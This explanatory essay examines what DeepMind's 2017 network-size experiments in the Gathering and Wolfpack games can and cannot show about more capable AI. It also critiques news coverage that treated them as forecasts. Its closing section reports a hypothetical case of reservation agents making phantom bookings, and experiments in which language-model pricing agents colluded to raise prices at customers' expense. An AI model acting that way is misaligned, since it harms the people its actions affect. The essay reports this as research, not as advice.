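# What model-size ablations in small multi-agent games can and cannot tell us about scaling

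## Social dilemmas, learning agents and network size

In a model-size ablation, researchers change the size of a neural network, hold the other settings fixed and compare the resulting behaviour. In a few of these experiments, the networks control the players in a small game, and researchers study whether the players cooperate. If a larger network cooperates less in a toy game, is that evidence about how more capable AI systems will behave?

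In the best-known case, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) compared two network sizes in two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. The larger network defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. The paper adds that the number of hidden units (a network's internal computing elements) "may be interpreted as their cognitive capacity". How far the results generalize from networks a few dozen units wide to AI in general depends on what the games reward and how network size affects a learning agent, though the remark about cognitive capacity makes this generalization look easy.

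### The payoffs of a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which all players do better if all cooperate, but each has a motive to defect. In the simplest version two players choose once, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or defect. Four numbers then describe the whole game. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation. Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

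- R > P: mutual cooperation pays better than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation pays better than being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: two players who always cooperate earn more than two who take turns exploiting each other.
- Either T > R, which is called greed, or P > S, which is called fear, or both.

The last condition supplies the dilemma, since without it a player could never gain by defecting. Its two names have nothing to do with feelings. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, reserves them for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, and experiments on neural networks need the same restraint. Three classic games satisfy the conditions in different ways. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues used, they look like this:

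| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so two self-interested players end with 1 point each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. In chicken, a player does better to defect against a cooperator (4 points instead of 3) but to cooperate against a defector (1 instead of 0).

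The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, which Long (2019) retells in *Escaping the State of Nature*. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but a hare runs past one of them. In this game, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate (4 instead of 3), and a player has reason to defect only if it expects its partner to defect. A player that gets better at maximising its own payoff will therefore defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma but cooperate in a stag hunt with a reliable partner, so even in games this small there is no general link between playing well and cooperating.

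The definition extends to larger groups. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine such games for training and testing learning agents, compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. Fear then means that defectors earn more than cooperators when few players cooperate, and greed means that they earn more when many do.

### Games played over many steps

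In a payoff table, cooperating is a button. In most real dilemmas it is a course of conduct that takes time and some skill, and this is the feature that Leibo and colleagues wanted to capture. They used Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states, such as the possible positions of everything on a grid. At each step every player receives an observation, often of only part of the state, and picks an action. The current state and the actions of all players together fix the probabilities of the next state, and they also fix the reward each player receives. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions from observations. When both players follow given policies from a starting state s₀, the long-term payoff to one of them is

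V(s₀) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are that player's rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the default in the 2017 experiments, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The payoff depends on both policies, because the partner's actions also move the state.

A *sequential* social dilemma is a Markov game that contains a social dilemma. To test whether a game is one, experimenters class some policies as cooperative and others as defecting, play them against each other, and enter the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. The game qualifies if the resulting R, P, S and T satisfy the four conditions.

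Policies don't come labelled as cooperation or defection, so Leibo and colleagues classified them using a behaviour metric, a measured quantity such as how often a player fires a beam at its rival, with two thresholds. They counted policies below the lower threshold as cooperation, policies above the upper one as defection, and those in between as neither. But a player that never learned how to cooperate (a competence failure) can get the same score on the metric as a player that could cooperate and does not (a cooperation failure).

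### How the players learn

The players in the 2017 study start with no strategy and acquire one by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. The quantity Q(s, a) is the long-term payoff a player can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. A player with correct Q-values would only need to pick the action with the highest one. It starts with wrong values and corrects them after each step:

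Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the player's new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the gap between the better-informed estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best value in the new situation is 3, and γ is 0.99. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so the gap is 1.97, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to about 2.2. The player sometimes acts at random to discover actions that it currently undervalues. In the 2017 experiments, it acted at random all the time at the start of training and a tenth of the time at the end.

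A table with a separate value for every situation is impractical when the situations are images, because almost no image occurs twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs one value per action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error, and an adjustment made for one image also changes the values of similar images. This lets the network generalise, but it can also make training fail. Earlier work had shown that Q-learning with such networks can diverge, with the estimates growing without bound.

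Two techniques make training steadier. The player stores past experience and trains on random samples of it ("experience replay"), so that consecutive, nearly identical moments do not dominate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later version of the deep Q-network that also computes the better-informed estimate from a frozen copy of the network and updates that copy only occasionally.

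Leibo and colleagues gave each player its own deep Q-network and let the two learn *independently*. An independent learner learns from its own rewards and treats the other player as part of the environment, without modeling it as a learner. But the other player is also learning and changes in response, so a strategy that worked earlier may later fail. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls this the moving target problem. Proofs that single-agent learning converges assume a fixed environment, so they don't apply here. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that independent learners may fail to converge but often do acceptably in practice. They remain a standard baseline in SocialJax.

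Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises by habit. They described independence as a kind of bounded rationality, in which players do not reason about each other's learning. These players have no process for deliberating about whether to trust someone, and enlarging the network does not add one.

### What a larger network changes

Capacity here means the size of the network that controls a player, measured in hidden units, layers or parameters (the adjustable weights). The default player of 2017 had an input of 16 by 21 coloured grid squares, two hidden layers of 32 units and eight outputs, one per action. If the layers are fully connected, it has about 34,000 parameters.

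More hidden units let the network represent more complicated functions from observations to values. A small network can represent a rule like "move towards the nearest fruit". When the right move depends jointly on where the fruit is, where the partner is and which way the partner faces, a small network may give nearly the same values to observations that call for different actions.

Size also affects how fast and how steadily a network learns, and from which data. In reinforcement learning, a player's current policy determines what it experiences next. Mnih and colleagues gave the example of a player whose highest-valued action is to move left, so its training data come mostly from the left-hand side. With two learners, each player's policy also affects what the other experiences. If a larger network learns a skill a little sooner, its partner responds to the changed behavior, and that response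 changes what the larger network learns next.

Capability is what a system can do, measured by its performance on tasks. Capacity is only one of its causes, and a larger network does not always perform better, even in a single-player game. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents of different sizes on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. The larger of two networks did better at a small training budget, the smaller did better at three times that budget, and the larger did better again at ten times. A comparison at a single budget could therefore have favored either size. The researchers conjecture that around the middle budget the agents were replacing fighting with a more rewarding skill, finding the way into a dungeon. An agent that replaces one skill with another can reuse its capacity and does not need more.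 The smaller network also trains on more of the game for the same amount of computation.

Language models show the same gap on a much larger scale. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark scores, then divided that number by the given model's actual parameter count. Across 29 open models, the best value of this ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. One model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model released some four months earlier, because better data and training methods made up for its smaller size.

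Some improvements still come only from increasing model size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on obscure facts that no one could work out by reasoning, and found that scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Release date made no detectable difference. A network has to store such facts in its parameters, and each parameter holds only about two to four bits. Whether cooperation depends on size in the same way is an open question, and the fact that an experiment varied size is not a good reason to assume that it does.

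### Ablations and scaling laws

The word "ablation" came into AI from biology, where researchers remove part of an organism to learn what the part does. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits the name to Newell in 1975 and describes the classic procedure as removing components from a system one by one and evaluating what is left. The term is now used more loosely. *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well AI systems plan ablation studies, also counts changing a component, which is the sense that applies to model-size ablations.

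A model-size ablation estimates the effect of changing from one network size to another on the behaviour metric, in one game with one learning algorithm and one group of settings. Even this requires repeated training runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineers and computer scientists, puts the practical minimum at ten independent runs with different random seeds. A thousand episodes between one trained pair of networks do not help much, because they all come from a single training run. He also calls a result at a single working point "an anecdote" and asks for tests under several conditions.

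A scaling law makes a bolder claim. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines scaling laws as systematic relationships between a model's size, or the time, data or computation that goes into it, and its performance. In practice a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a measured quantity at sizes nobody has tried yet. The standard one for language models is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and E the error that no model can remove. To fit A, B, a and b, DeepMind trained over 400 models in 2022, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, as *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts. The smallest of them was some two thousand times the size of the default player in the 2017 games.

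Researchers have been slower to find such laws in reinforcement learning, and the work by Zheng and colleagues gives an idea of the effort involved. They first worked out how the best learning rate and batch size change with the training budget, so that no network size suffered from settings tuned for another. They then trained several sizes at each of six budgets, with ten seeds for each configuration. They fitted the law to the five smaller budgets and checked its prediction at the sixth, which was ten times larger than the fifth. The predicted best network size was 3% off in Craftax and 31% off in Starpilot, a shooting game.

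The agents' average score extrapolated badly, but a rating based on which agent beat which on the same levels extrapolated well. Even so, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law holds across all reinforcement-learning environments.

A comparison of two sizes has none of this support. With enough seeds, it can establish the direction of change between those two sizes, but the trend could reverse just beyond them, and the Craftax agents show that such reversals occur. There is also no reason to presume that the rate of beam-firing changes smoothly with network size, when even the ordinary game score did not change smoothly enough with computation to support a forecast.

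## The 2017 experiment with Gathering and Wolfpack

In their first two experiments, Leibo and colleagues varied the environment, changing how scarce the food was in Gathering and how large the reward for a joint hunt was in Wolfpack. In the third, they varied the players, including the size of their networks.

### Gathering

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples. An apple gives 1 point to the player that takes it, then disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" the rival and remove it from the game for a while. Tagging earns no points directly, but it leaves the player with all the apples to itself until the rival returns.

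A longer regrowth time makes apples scarcer, and a longer removal time makes a successful attack worth more. Leibo and colleagues trained the players for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Players fired more often when they trained with scarce apples or long removals. A player gains nothing by removing its rival when apples grow back faster than one player can pick them.

Leibo and colleagues measured defection in Gathering by the beam-use rate, the number of shots a player fires divided by the number of steps when both players are in the game. Steps when one player is missing do not count, because the other has nobody to shoot at. If both are present for 800 of the 1,000 steps and a player fires 40 times, its rate is 0.05.

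The firing rate counts every shot, hit or miss. A player with good aim needs fewer shots to remove its rival, so a higher rate could mean more successful attacks or just more misses. Some shots are also random, because late in training the players still picked a random action a tenth of the time. One of their eight actions was firing the beam, so random choices alone would make a player fire on about one step in 80.

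In other games, a high firing rate can be cooperative. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), a study of agents that favour certain others in a social network, describes agents that attacked to protect their group's resources from depletion. Gathering has only two players and its apples always grow back, so the players have no group or stock to defend, and firing is a more reliable sign of defection there.

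### Wolfpack

Two players, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close. Leibo and colleagues explain the larger reward with a story in which two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers better than one.

The behaviour metric in Wolfpack is two minus the average number of wolves per capture. If both wolves are involved in a share p of captures, the average is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so the metric is 1 − p. This is the share of captures with only one wolf nearby, which is why the paper's graphs label it the lone-wolf capture rate.

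A larger bonus for joint captures, or a larger capture radius, led to more wolves per capture. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. They either found each other first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited next to it until the other arrived. The radius also affects the metric directly, because with a large radius a wolf that merely happens to be nearby counts as part of the hunt.

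A defecting player in Gathering shoots its rival out of the game, whereas a defecting wolf in Wolfpack hunts without its partner and attacks no other player. The paper's comparison of "defection" across the two games therefore covers two quite different kinds of behavior.

### The default player

Both games ran on the same grid engine and used the same kind of player. Each player saw a window of 16 by 21 squares in three colour channels, reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam or stand still.

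Assuming that every unit takes input from all the units in the layer before it, and that each unit also has a bias (a constant added to its input), the parameter count of the default network, with its two hidden layers of 32 units, works out as follows:

- Input: 3 × 16 × 21 = 1,008 numbers, with no parameters of their own.
- First hidden layer: 1,008 × 32 + 32 = 32,288 parameters.
- Second hidden layer: 32 × 32 + 32 = 1,056.
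- Output layer: 32 × 8 + 8 = 264.
- Total: 33,608.

About 96% of the parameters are in the first layer, which processes the picture, so doubling the width of both hidden layers to 64 units would roughly double the total, to 69,256.

The network has no memory and its only input is the current window, so a player can't respond to past attacks or help unless some trace of them is still in view. This mostly rules out tit for tat, the strategy of copying what the partner did last time, even in wider networks.

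### Which dilemmas the games contain

Leibo and colleagues tested for social dilemmas with two-by-two payoff tables, using cooperative and defecting policies trained in different environments. In Gathering, the cooperators were trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and the defectors with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, the cooperators were trained with a large radius and a large group bonus, and the defectors with a small radius and a small bonus.

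The researchers paired these policies for one episode at a time until the average scores settled, and built a separate table of these averages for each setting of the game.

As an invented example, suppose two cooperators score 30 each and two defectors score 20 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator scores 45 and its partner scores 10. Then R = 30, P = 20, T = 45 and S = 10, so greed (T − R) is 15 and fear (P − S) is 10. Mutual cooperation scores higher than mutual defection or being exploited, and 2R = 60 exceeds T + S = 55, so this setting would count as a prisoner's dilemma.

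Most of the Gathering settings that met the conditions were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. The fear comes from the fact that a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets the lowest score. Two aggressive players do better than that because they tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. The peaceful player never gets that time.

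The Wolfpack tables included prisoner's dilemmas, chicken and stag hunts, the three classic types, though some settings produced no dilemma. This variety complicates the network-size result, because Leibo and colleagues compared the two sizes across a range of group bonuses. Some of those settings may have been stag hunts, in which a player does best to cooperate with a cooperating partner. If so, part of the extra cooperation from the larger network could reflect players getting better at earning their own reward. The graphs show the size of the bonus but not the type of dilemma, so a reader can't tell which settings were stag hunts.

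The tables are also limited because they show only what certain fixed policies earn against each other. A policy trained where apples are plentiful may play poorly where they are scarce, so its low score there could reflect inexperience as well as exploitation.

### Changing the players

Leibo and colleagues took the question for their third experiment from social psychology, where researchers have linked people's cooperation to traits such as trust and concern for future consequences. They acknowledged that their players have no internal variables that correspond directly to these traits, but still thought it worth seeing what such simple learners could do. They changed three settings of the learning agent and, for each one, plotted the behaviour metric against the scarcity of apples in Gathering and against the group bonus in Wolfpack.

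| Change to the player | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | Rose | Rose |
| Larger store of experience | Fell | Fell |
| Larger network | Rose | Fell |

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a higher discount factor favours tagging in Gathering because a player must first spend time on the attack and only afterwards collects apples undisturbed. At the default factor of 0.99, an apple 50 steps away is worth about 61% of an apple now. At 0.9 it would be worth about 0.5%, so an attack would hardly ever seem worthwhile. When apples were very abundant, even the players with the higher discount factor did not learn to defect.

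The paper offers no such explanation for Wolfpack, where the result is more surprising. A wolf that waits beside the prey for a partner also gives up a reward now for a larger one later, so one might expect more patient wolves to cooperate more.

The second setting was the amount of past experience a player keeps and trains on. Leibo and colleagues label this "batch size" in their graphs. The term usually means the number of examples in a single training update, but in their text it refers to all the stored experience. A larger store gives a player more experience of its partner's behaviour. They argue that in Gathering the extra experience helps a player dodge the beam more than aim it, and that in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

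Of the three settings, only network size moved defection in opposite directions in the two games. In Gathering, a larger network increased defection, measured by firing, while a larger store of experience reduced it. Both changes would normally count as improvements to a learning agent, so "better learners defect more" is not a fair summary of the findings, even for Gathering.

Leibo and colleagues write only of "two different network sizes". Neither their account of the result nor the caption to the graphs gives the number of hidden units in each network, the number of training runs behind each curve, or any error bars. DeepMind's announcement, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), labels the networks "small" and "large" in its description of the graphs. We cannot say how much defection changes when a network doubles in width because the unit counts are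 missing, and it is hard to judge whether the gap between the small and large networks exceeds the ordinary variation between training runs without knowing the number of runs.

In the announcement, Leibo and colleagues report that the larger network was more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity. If each point on the curve came from separate training runs, chance alone would be unlikely to make the same network more aggressive every time. This makes the direction of the effect, under these settings, more credible than its size.

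### The explanation for the reversal

Leibo and colleagues explain the result by differences in how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, defection takes a larger network because a player must aim at a moving rival to tag it, but can almost ignore the rival when collecting apples. In Wolfpack, cooperation takes a larger network because wolves must coordinate to hunt jointly, while a wolf hunting alone can ignore its partner.

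This explanation is plausible and covers both games. But Leibo and colleagues proposed it after seeing the curves, and they did not measure the difficulty of each behaviour separately. For example, they could have trained one player to tag a rival that follows a fixed route and checked whether the smaller network learned more slowly.

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" also notes that the most efficient form of cooperation in Gathering may need some coordination, because two peaceful players waste effort when they head for the same apple. A larger network might therefore improve both cooperation and tagging, so the explanation holds only if it helps more with tagging.

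If a larger network defects more because it can learn a harder skill, the gap in defection between the two sizes should shrink as apples become plentiful, since the skill then adds no reward. The announcement describes the larger network as consistently more aggressive but gives no figures for the gap, so whether it shrinks remains unsettled.

Leibo and colleagues used the reversal to argue for their way of modelling dilemmas. Both games contain payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma type, so a payoff table alone represents them as the same game. Whatever the payoffs are, the table can't show that one behaviour is harder to carry out than the other. Showing that requires a game played over many steps.

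The researchers drew a practical lesson for social scientists. Anyone modelling a real dilemma should ask whether it is more like Gathering, where peaceful behaviour is the easy default, or more like Wolfpack, where cooperation is harder to learn. Their examples were where people choose to sit in a lecture hall and how a community uses a resource that may or may not renew itself. In the announcement, they compared the trained agents to *homo economicus*, the rational individual of economic theory, and hoped for a better understanding of the economy, traffic and the environment. They mentioned systems of artificial agents alongside human ones, but it was later coverage, not the researchers, that treated the results as a forecast of how AI systems will behave as they become more capable.

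### Replication

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the network-size comparison in either game, though researchers have used both games since 2017 to answer other questions. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) used a fruit-gathering game to test players that estimate how cooperative their partner is and respond accordingly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) rebuilt Gathering on a 38-by-16 grid with about 120 places for apples, and tested policies that language models wrote. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) used Wolfpack to compare methods for working with unfamiliar teammates, in groups of up to nine.

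*MAgent* (2017), a platform for simulating very large numbers of agents, demonstrates a separate game with a similar name, "gathering", in which agents can eat food or kill their rivals to monopolise it. The agents learn to rush for the food and then to attack when two of them come close. This gives some support to the finding from Gathering that competition over limited food can produce attacks, but the demonstration did not compare network sizes.

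The public code does not fill the gap either. HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent* provides a Gathering-style environment and a player that anyone can retrain in a couple of minutes, but its documentation reports no test of network size. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, which Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques developed with help from Leibo, includes two other games, Cleanup and Harvest. SocialJax, which Leibo co-authored, includes neither Gathering nor Wolfpack, and Guo and colleagues use it to compare learning algorithms and ways of sharing rewards.

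The closest thing to a size comparison comes from a different social dilemma. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared networks of 64 and 128 nodes and used 128 because the results were more consistent, with much narrower confidence intervals around the level of cooperation by the end of training. The comparison was meant to find a reliable setting for a study of punishment, not a trend in cooperation, but it bears on the 2017 graphs. If small networks vary more from run to run, a curve based on a few runs of a small network could sit well above or below its true average, and the gap to the larger network would be misleading.

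Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to repeating the experiment. Guo and colleagues report that SocialJax can run a billion steps of Coins, one of its simpler games, in under three hours on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a training run of 40 million steps would take about seven minutes. Someone would first have to write Gathering for SocialJax, and a game more complicated than Coins would run more slowly. But if Gathering ran as fast as Coins, training five network sizes ten times each would take about six hours for each setting of the game.

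## How the results became claims about more capable AI

Leibo and colleagues compared networks with different numbers of hidden units. News reports soon described this as a comparison between more and less intelligent AI, and some also warned about robots and the future of humanity.

The wording had already shifted between DeepMind's paper and its announcement. In the paper, "cognitive capacity" is only a possible interpretation of network size. Leibo and colleagues dropped that hedge in the announcement's opening summary, where they wrote that cooperation depends on the environment and on "the agents' cognitive capacity". Further down they wrote of "the capacity to implement more complex strategies". They mentioned small and large networks only in the graphs, so anyone who skipped the graphs would not have learned that the experiments varied network size. They did report both trends, though,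 and concluded that greater capacity "may yield either more or less cooperation", depending on the situation.

Journalists then described the larger networks as more intelligent. Bloomberg News's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) uses the phrase "more intelligent agents that drew on larger neural networks", SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) uses "a smarter AI", and Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* uses "the more intelligent the AI network is". The larger network may well have been the better player, but the graphs of the size comparison show only how often players fired or hunted alone, not how many points they earned. Leibo and colleagues also did not test the players on anything outside the two games.

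### What the news reports kept

Of nine news reports from the time that mentioned network size, six gave both trends, two gave only the Gathering trend and one gave only the Wolfpack trend. These nine are not all of the coverage, but more of them had one-sided headlines than one-sided stories. Gizmodo's *Google Test Of AI's Killer Instinct Shows We Should Be Very Careful* gives both trends below its headline. New Equipment Digest's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) is the Bloomberg story with a new summary line, which describes DeepMind's AI as growing more aggressive "the more human its 'brain' was". The story itself also includes the Wolfpack result.

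Leibo and colleagues used the phrase "highly aggressive", which appeared in several headlines, to describe policies that players learned in the first experiment when apples were scarce or removals were long. The phrase did not refer to the effect of network size. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* combined this finding with the one about network size and reported that "advanced neural networks" become highly aggressive in competition. The article also described Wolfpack as a game that rewards cooperation, but left out that the larger network cooperated more there.

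ScienceAlert's *Google Deep Mind Has Learned to Become Highly Aggressive in Stressful Situations* made the same omission. The researchers tested only two sizes, but the article reported that aggression set in as they tested "more and more complex forms of DeepMind". It also said that the AI turned to aggression when it felt that it was about to lose, but Gathering has no winner or loser, since a player earns one point per apple whatever its rival collects. The researchers fixed the scarcity of apples for each training run, so the peaceful and aggressive players were different players with different training, not the same players reacting as the apples ran out. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) gave both trends and explained correctly that aiming is hard, but still described the players as starting out peaceful and turning hostile as the fruit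 dwindles.

ScienceAlert closed by warning that AI systems in charge of competing interests could end up in "all-out war" unless people balance their objectives. Its example was traffic lights that slow cars down and driverless cars that look for the fastest route. OODA Loop's *Google's new AI has learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations* (2017) reposted only the passage on network size in Gathering.

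International Business Times UK's *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI to see if they become 'aggressive'* reported instead that smarter agents are more likely to cooperate, and did not say how behaviour in Gathering changed with model size. It also misstated the explanation, saying that cooperation in Wolfpack takes more computational power than Gathering does. Leibo and colleagues had compared joint hunting with lone hunting, both within Wolfpack.

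The most explicit extension of the game results to humans appeared in a Fortune magazine article, *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate* (Morris, 2017). Morris quoted DeepMind's sentence about agents with more capacity tagging their rivals more often, and concluded that smart robots have no inherent hesitation to harm one another, or presumably any human in their way. That conclusion doesn't depend on network size, because no player in Gathering loses points for firing. The only reason to hold back is the time that firing takes. Morris also reported the Wolfpack trend and questioned the experiment's assumptions, writing that people are not consistently rational and that designers could give robots rules that override their narrow goals.

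The story was still circulating in October 2018, when a column in The Washington Times (2018) presented the apple game as a discovery of "a few months ago" and said the systems would shoot to injure or even kill. In Gathering, though, a tagged player comes back after a fixed number of steps. Another later article, IFLScience's *Google's AI Becomes Aggressive in Certain Situations*, responded to the "highly aggressive" reports by giving both trends. It concluded that nobody can assume an AI will be cooperative or competitive, even with a simple objective.

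### The first objections

Some readers objected within days. In *News distortion example* (2017), a blogger compared DeepMind's announcement with an article in the British tabloid the Daily Express. The article opened with the downfall of humanity and never mentioned the cooperative game. Leibo told Bloomberg News that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment, and that the players had no short-term memory and so could not infer anything about each other's intentions.

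In *Artificial intelligence*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Loukides (2017) wrote that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. He argued that a program playing a game with lasers will fire them when this helps it score, and that nobody should expect it to work out moral rules for itself. He advised against giving AIs guns. The World Economic Forum republished the essay as *AI learned to betray others. Here's why that's okay*, although the players in Gathering make no promises that they could break.

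Loukides's answer counters the idea that the players showed malice, but "nothing at all" is an overstatement. The beam made firing possible, but it does not explain why players fired more when apples were scarce, or why the larger network fired more than the smaller one with the same beam. Loukides mentioned neither network size nor Wolfpack, so he did not address the size trend.

*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post from REINS, a research project at Utrecht University, is more accurate. The blogger was "surprised that they are surprised", because the outcome obviously depends on the game. The post argues that more sophisticated strategies only make the difference between games clearer, and that the system, which only optimises a function, has acquired no compassion or morality.

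But the post reverses the two findings, reporting more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This may be a slip, but the blogger still called the behaviour in the two games "fairly obvious" while describing the opposite of what happened. An explanation that seems to fit both a result and its opposite can't have predicted either. The same caution applies to DeepMind's own explanation, which also came after the result.

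### The inference in four premises

Nobody in the 2017 coverage set out the full argument from the graphs to advanced AI. It needs four premises:

1. Network size stands for intelligence, so the player with the larger network is the more capable one.
2. The behaviour metric stands for cooperativeness, so a player that fires more often is a less cooperative agent.
3. The trend between the two tested sizes continues to far larger systems.
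4. The game resembles the situations that matter.

The same premises lead to the conclusion that more capable AI will cooperate less when applied to the results from Gathering, and that it will cooperate more when applied to those from Wolfpack. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires a narrower fourth premise, that the situations that matter resemble Gathering and not Wolfpack, and the optimistic conclusion requires the reverse. The size comparison can't support either version of the premise, because it contains no information about which game the world is more like.

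Leibo and colleagues tentatively accepted the first premise and used the second as a working definition within each game. They did not assert the third, and they treated the fourth as a question that a modeller has to answer separately for each real situation.

ScienceAlert accepted all four, though it only implied the third. Morris accepted the first two and applied the result to robots and people, but his remarks about human irrationality and built-in rules count against the fourth. Loukides rejected the second and fourth because he saw a program that shoots in a game as only "exterminating bits". He did not address the other two. The REINS blogger accepted a version of the first that refers to sophistication of strategy instead of intelligence. The blogger rejected any reading of the second that treats cooperation as a moral trait, and rejected the fourth as a general claim.

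The public argument was almost entirely about the second and fourth premises, which concern whether a laser in a game is real aggression. Nobody discussed the third premise, which has the least support because the experiment compared only two model sizes.

### Does capability bring cooperation?

People also hold general views about capable AI and cooperation that do not depend on these games. One is that sufficiently capable agents will find their way to cooperation. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, set out several versions of this view in order to answer them, so a proponent might put the case more strongly:

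- A capable enough system could model everyone it deals with, predict their responses and plan around them. Interaction is then just a harder prediction problem, which further scaling will solve.
- Competition will do the work, because users, regulators and markets will drop systems that do not cooperate.
- Developers can train cooperation directly, as they already train models to be helpful and harmless.

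The first version is closest to the Wolfpack result, in which agents with larger networks hunted together more. But the argument for it is based on what prediction could achieve, and the arguments for the other two are based on selection and training. None of the three is based on an experiment that varied network size.

Trivedi and four co-authors, including Leibo, argue the opposite, that capability alone will not produce cooperation. They use "solipsistic" to describe a way of building AI that treats the world as fixed and other agents as part of that world. In their opening example, set on a Friday evening in 2027, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and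 hundreds of people can't eat out, although every system has done its own job well.

The mathematical core of their argument is short. Let J be a system's performance after deployment, and let θ be a setting that its developers adjust to improve its score in training. Other actors, such as users, companies or rival systems, follow policies πⱼ that change in response. Then

dJ/dθ = (∂J/∂θ with the others held fixed) + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ)

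The first term is the gain the system would make if nobody reacted. The sum is the effect of everyone's reactions. If a small increase in θ would gain the system 3 without reactions, but the reactions reduce that by 5, the deployed system has a net loss of 2 while its training score rises. Trivedi and colleagues call this the self-undermining property. They expect it to grow with capability, because a system that exploits a pattern more thoroughly gives others a stronger reason to change their behaviour.

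One of their assumptions is that the reactions harm the deployed system. This is reasonable for phantom bookings and for Gathering, where a rival that learns to dodge or shoot back leaves the attacker with fewer apples. It doesn't fit Wolfpack, where a wolf that gets better at joint hunting gives its partner a reason to stay close. That helps both wolves, so the second term is positive. The theorem therefore applies only to some kinds of interaction, much as the direction of the 2017 trend depended on the game.

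Trivedi and colleagues also use "cooperation" in a different sense, to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. This process can include competition between individuals, and a firing rate does not measure it. More coordination between AI systems is also not always good for everyone else. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models cooperated at customers' expense, arriving at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

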